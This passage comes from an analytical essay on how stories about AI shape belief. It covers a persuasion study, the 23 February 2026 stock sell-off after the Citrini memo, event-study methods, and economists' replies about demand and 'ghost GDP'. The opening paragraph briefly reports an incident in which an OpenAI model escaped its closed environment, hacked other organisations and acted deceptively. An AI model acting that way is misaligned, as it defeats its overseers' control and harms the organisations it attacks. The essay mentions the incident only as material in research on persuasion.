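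The second script replaced the executives with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its closed environment, hacked other organisations and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says future catastrophes no longer seemed implausible to participants.

This is the best available sign that a story about an AI agent can make a larger danger believable, but the script had also changed in other ways. The new story was true, and the script now acknowledged that the risks sounded like science fiction. A true impersonal story, such as a documented fall in hiring across an industry, might have worked as well. Engagious gives no figures for the size of the effect.

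Persuading people that AI could cause a catastrophe may also matter less for policy than campaigners assume. In the first round, participants supported all six proposed measures, including compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

### What share prices did on 23 February 2026

Citrini published its memo on a Sunday, so American investors could first trade on it the next day, 23 February. The table combines figures from three news reports: *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (Choe 2026, Associated Press), *With his tariff plan in tatters* (Edwards 2026, Fortune), and *Taleb, Citrini fuel AI scare trade as IBM drops most* (Vlastelica and Ford, Bloomberg).

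| Index or share | Change on 23 February |
|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.0% |
| Dow Jones Industrial Average | −1.7% |
| Nasdaq composite | −1.1% |
| Software companies | −3.8% |
| IBM | −13%, its worst day since 2000 |
| DoorDash, American Express, KKR, Blackstone | −6% or worse |
| Uber, Mastercard, Visa, Capital One, Apollo | −4% or worse |

The S&P 500 rose 0.8% on Tuesday, recovering about three-quarters of the loss. IBM regained 3%. Rennison (2026) wrote in the New York Times article *Bleak research report stokes AI debate on Wall Street* that the memo was one factor in a "modest decline".

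Investors also had plenty of other news to consider. The previous Friday, the Supreme Court had struck down many of President Trump's tariffs. He announced a new 10% tariff the same day and raised it to 15% on Saturday. On Monday Anthropic said in a blog post that its Claude Code tool could help modernise COBOL, an old programming language that runs mainly on IBM computers. Nassim Taleb, the author of *The Black Swan*, warned that some software companies might go bankrupt. Airline shares fell because of a snowstorm, and shares in the drugmaker Novo Nordisk fell 16% after a disappointing trial. Choe attributed the day's fall to the tariffs and to fears about AI competition, without mentioning Citrini.

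For weeks, investors had also been selling shares in companies that AI might harm. Choe's *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (2026) attributed the S&P 500's 1.6% fall on 12 February, ten days before the memo appeared, to this selling. Reuters' *Skittish investors spooked as dystopian AI outlooks go viral* (2026) reported that American software shares had fallen 24% that year by 24 February, and described two other gloomy essays on AI that investors had shared that month.

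The timing isn't clear evidence that the memo caused the sell-off either. Early on Monday, S&P 500 futures, which indicate where the market is likely to open, were down only 0.22%. *Stocks sell off as traders wake up to the realization* (Edwards, 2026) linked the early selling to tariffs, although the memo had been public since Sunday. The market even rose briefly that morning. Many investors may have read the memo only later in the day, or sold because they saw others selling.

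Individual companies' share prices are better evidence of the memo's effect than the indices. Tariffs and Anthropic's post about COBOL don't easily explain why shares in DoorDash, a food delivery company, fell by at least 6%, whereas the memo describes cheap new apps taking its business. The memo is a less likely cause of IBM's fall, since Anthropic's post was directly about software that runs on IBM's machines.

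### Can an event study separate the causes?

An event study estimates how a share would normally have moved, given what the market did, and treats the rest as the effect of the news. The abnormal return of share *i* on day *t* is

> AR = R − (α + β × Rₘ)

where R is the share's return, Rₘ is the return on a comparison portfolio, and α and β describe how the share usually moves with that portfolio. Researchers then add up the abnormal returns over a few days.

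Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, used this method on 31 companies to study the COBOL news, which he dated to 24 February. Eight sell services for old computer systems, sixteen are financial firms that may depend on such systems, and seven are software and infrastructure companies used for comparison. Gong gives totals for two periods, one starting a trading day earlier than the other, so the difference between them is the figure for 23 February.

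| Group | 23–25 February | 24–25 February | 23 February alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service companies | −6.39% | −0.92% | −5.47% |
| Financial firms | −2.61% | +0.26% | −2.87% |

Most of the service companies' fall therefore happened on the day when investors were reacting to the memo, the COBOL post and the tariffs at once. Citrini's memo also names American Express and Capital One, which are among the financial firms, and ServiceNow and Salesforce, which are in the comparison portfolio. If the memo pushed ServiceNow and Salesforce down, the comparison would understate its effect.

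Gong presents the results as exploratory and doesn't try to separate the memo's effect from that of the other news. No published event study appears to have done so. Minute-by-minute prices might help, because the memo came out on Sunday and Anthropic's post on Monday. Researchers could also compare the companies Citrini named with similar ones it didn't.

### The replies, link by link

Citadel Securities' *2026 global intelligence crisis* (2026) and the economist Paul Krugman both rejected the memo's conclusion, but they disputed different parts of its argument. In the memo's loop, better AI leads to layoffs, layoffs reduce spending, and lower spending leads to more purchases of AI.

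Citadel Securities starts with the speed of layoffs, arguing that companies can be slow to adopt AI even if it improves quickly. New technologies usually spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as the remaining uses become less profitable. In early 2026, job adverts for software engineers were 11% higher than a year before, and survey data showed little change in daily use of AI at work. These figures are evidence against a crisis having already begun, but they are weaker evidence about 2027, because the start of an S-curve looks flat even if a steep rise follows.

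The economist Anil Kashyap made a similar objection in the Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry*, saying that large organisations could not respond nearly as fast as the memo assumes. Krugman was more willing to accept rapid disruption. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, he pointed out that streaming wiped out video rental shops within a few years. His objection was that such collapses hurt investors and workers in one industry without causing a general crisis.

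Citadel Securities also describes a limit on automation that the memo leaves out. Replacing office workers would take far more computing power than companies use now, which would push up its price. Companies would have no reason to automate a task once the computing cost more than a person. This argument holds if wages stay fixed, but in the memo they fall. Suppose the computing for a task costs $20 and a worker charges $30. The cost of computing would have to rise by half to save the job at the old wage, but by only a quarter if the worker accepted $25. Lower wages would help protect jobs, but they would also reduce the income that supports consumer spending.

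The main dispute is about the next step, whether layoffs would lower total spending. Krugman accepts that people hurt by AI will spend less. But he sees no reason for total demand to drop, because if AI raises productivity, prices fall and everyone else can buy more. Citadel Securities adds that profits don't disappear, because their owners can spend or invest them and governments can tax them. It concedes that people spend a smaller share of extra profits than of extra wages. If $100 moved from workers who would have spent $90 of it to shareholders who spent $40, consumption would fall by $50, and investment or government spending would have to rise by $50 to keep total spending the same.

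Krugman allows an exception if the people and companies that lose from AI have large debts, because they may then have to cut their spending by more than the winners increase theirs. He says there is no evidence for this, but the second half of Citrini's memo is about debt, so the two partly agree about the mechanism. They disagree about whether borrowers are fragile enough to trigger it. Data on household and company debt could help settle this.

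Citadel Securities also expects democratic governments to step in, whereas the politicians in Citrini's memo are still debating payments to displaced workers. The firm concludes that a lasting fall in demand would require faster adoption, "near-total labor substitution", no government response, almost no new investment and unlimited growth in computing. Near-total substitution is more than Citrini's crisis requires, since unemployment in the memo is 10.2% and almost nine in ten people in the labour force still have jobs.

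Neither reply directly addresses the last step, in which companies respond to weak sales by buying more AI. A critic could argue that companies with falling sales usually cut investment of every kind, or that lenders would refuse to finance the purchases.

Some commentators found partial support for the memo in economic history. Lichtenberg reports a discussion of the "Engels' pause", the economist Robert Allen's name for a period in Britain's industrial revolution when output per person grew but wages stagnated. This precedent fits a falling labour share but not a collapse in demand, because output kept growing.

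### Is "Ghost GDP" possible?

Citrini's memo uses "ghost GDP" to mean recorded output that "never circulates through the real economy". Citadel Securities objects that output cannot rise while total demand collapses, because in the national accounts output equals the sum of consumer spending, investment, government spending and net exports (exports minus imports). If output rises, at least one of these must rise too.

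If "Ghost GDP" means output that nobody buys, Citadel Securities is right. Unsold goods do count towards GDP, because statisticians treat additions to inventory as investment, but a company with full warehouses soon cuts production. AI services can't be stored, so computers that nobody pays to use add nothing to output.

If the phrase means output whose income goes mostly to the owners of AI, it is consistent with the accounts. In this invented example, consumer spending falls while companies build data centres:

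| | Before | During the building boom | After the boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer spending | 70 | 66 | 66 |
| Investment | 15 | 23 | 15 |
| Government spending | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Net exports | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| GDP | 100 | 104 | 96 |

During the boom, GDP grows by 4% although households buy less. When the boom ends, GDP is lower than at the start. The accounts balance in all three columns, as they always do, even in a depression. They rule out some combinations of figures but don't show that investment will replace lost consumer spending.

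Citadel Securities estimates AI investment at $650 billion a year, or about 2% of American GDP. Consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, so doubling AI investment would offset a fall of roughly 3% in consumer spending. The offset would be smaller if the extra money bought imported chips, since imports reduce net exports.

The objection also depends on the memo's timeline. The boom gives way to a recession in 2027, so output and demand eventually fall together. Productivity, which is output per hour worked, could still rise in the recession. If output fell by 2% and hours worked by 6%, productivity would rise by about 4%. "Ghost GDP" is therefore a misleading name for a possible situation, and Citrini could have avoided the dispute by saying who received the income and what they did with it.

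### What investors and critics understood

The critics' replies are some evidence that the memo is clear about causation. Krugman and Citadel Securities could each pick out a causal link and explain why it might fail and under what conditions it would hold. They could not have done this with a vague warning that AI would damage the economy.

But they did not follow everything. Krugman wrote that Citrini had focused on businesses that act as middlemen, such as DoorDash, more than on AI replacing human workers. Middlemen do feature in the memo, but its central loop starts with companies cutting office staff. If an economist like Krugman came away with a different starting point, less expert readers may have too. Christopher Waller, a governor of the Federal Reserve, dismissed the idea of mass unemployment while saying he had not read the memo "deeply".

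Although the memo is built from statistics, Jim Reid, a strategist at Deutsche Bank, told clients that its argument "leans heavily on narrative and emotion rather than hard evidence", Rennison reports.

Share prices show even less about whether people understood the memo. An investor could sell DoorDash after seeing its name in a frightening article, or because other people were selling, without following the argument from layoffs to mortgages. *AI 2027* gave investors less to act on because its leading company is fictional. The memo might therefore have affected prices more because it named real companies than because it told its story impersonally.

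A 1% fall also doesn't mean that investors believed the memo. In the memo's timeline, the S&P 500 approaches 8,000 in October 2026 and then drops 38% to about 4,960, which is 28% below its level on the Friday before publication. If investors otherwise expected prices to stay level, an increase of only about four percentage points in their estimate of the chance of such a crash would explain Monday's whole fall. Much of the fall probably had other causes, which would make the increase smaller.

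The Kent Clark Center asked its panel of financial economists whether a productivity boom driven by AI would substantially reduce the share prices of companies with many office workers. Weighted by confidence, 61% of responses were uncertain, 29% disagreed and 10% agreed.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have given readers the same AI future in both forms. The polls compared different arguments or subjects, Hou and colleagues varied the wording of explanations that had no plot, and the market reaction was to a single memo.

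Such an experiment would be practical. Researchers could tell one chain of events twice, once through named managers and officials and once through industries and statistics, keeping every cause, date and probability the same. They could ask readers to put the steps in order, say what would have changed the outcome, name who could have acted and estimate how likely the outcome was. Half the readers could answer again a week later, since stories and statistics fade from memory at different rates.

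A study needs more readers to detect a smaller effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about 16 ÷ d² people. Detecting an effect of 0.55, the average advantage of stories over essays, would take about 53 people in each group. Detecting an effect of 0.06, the average that Posavec found for agentive wording in Croatian, would take about 4,400 in each, or almost 9,000 in total. Surveys of that size exist. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) questioned 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why AI had not become a more divisive political issue.
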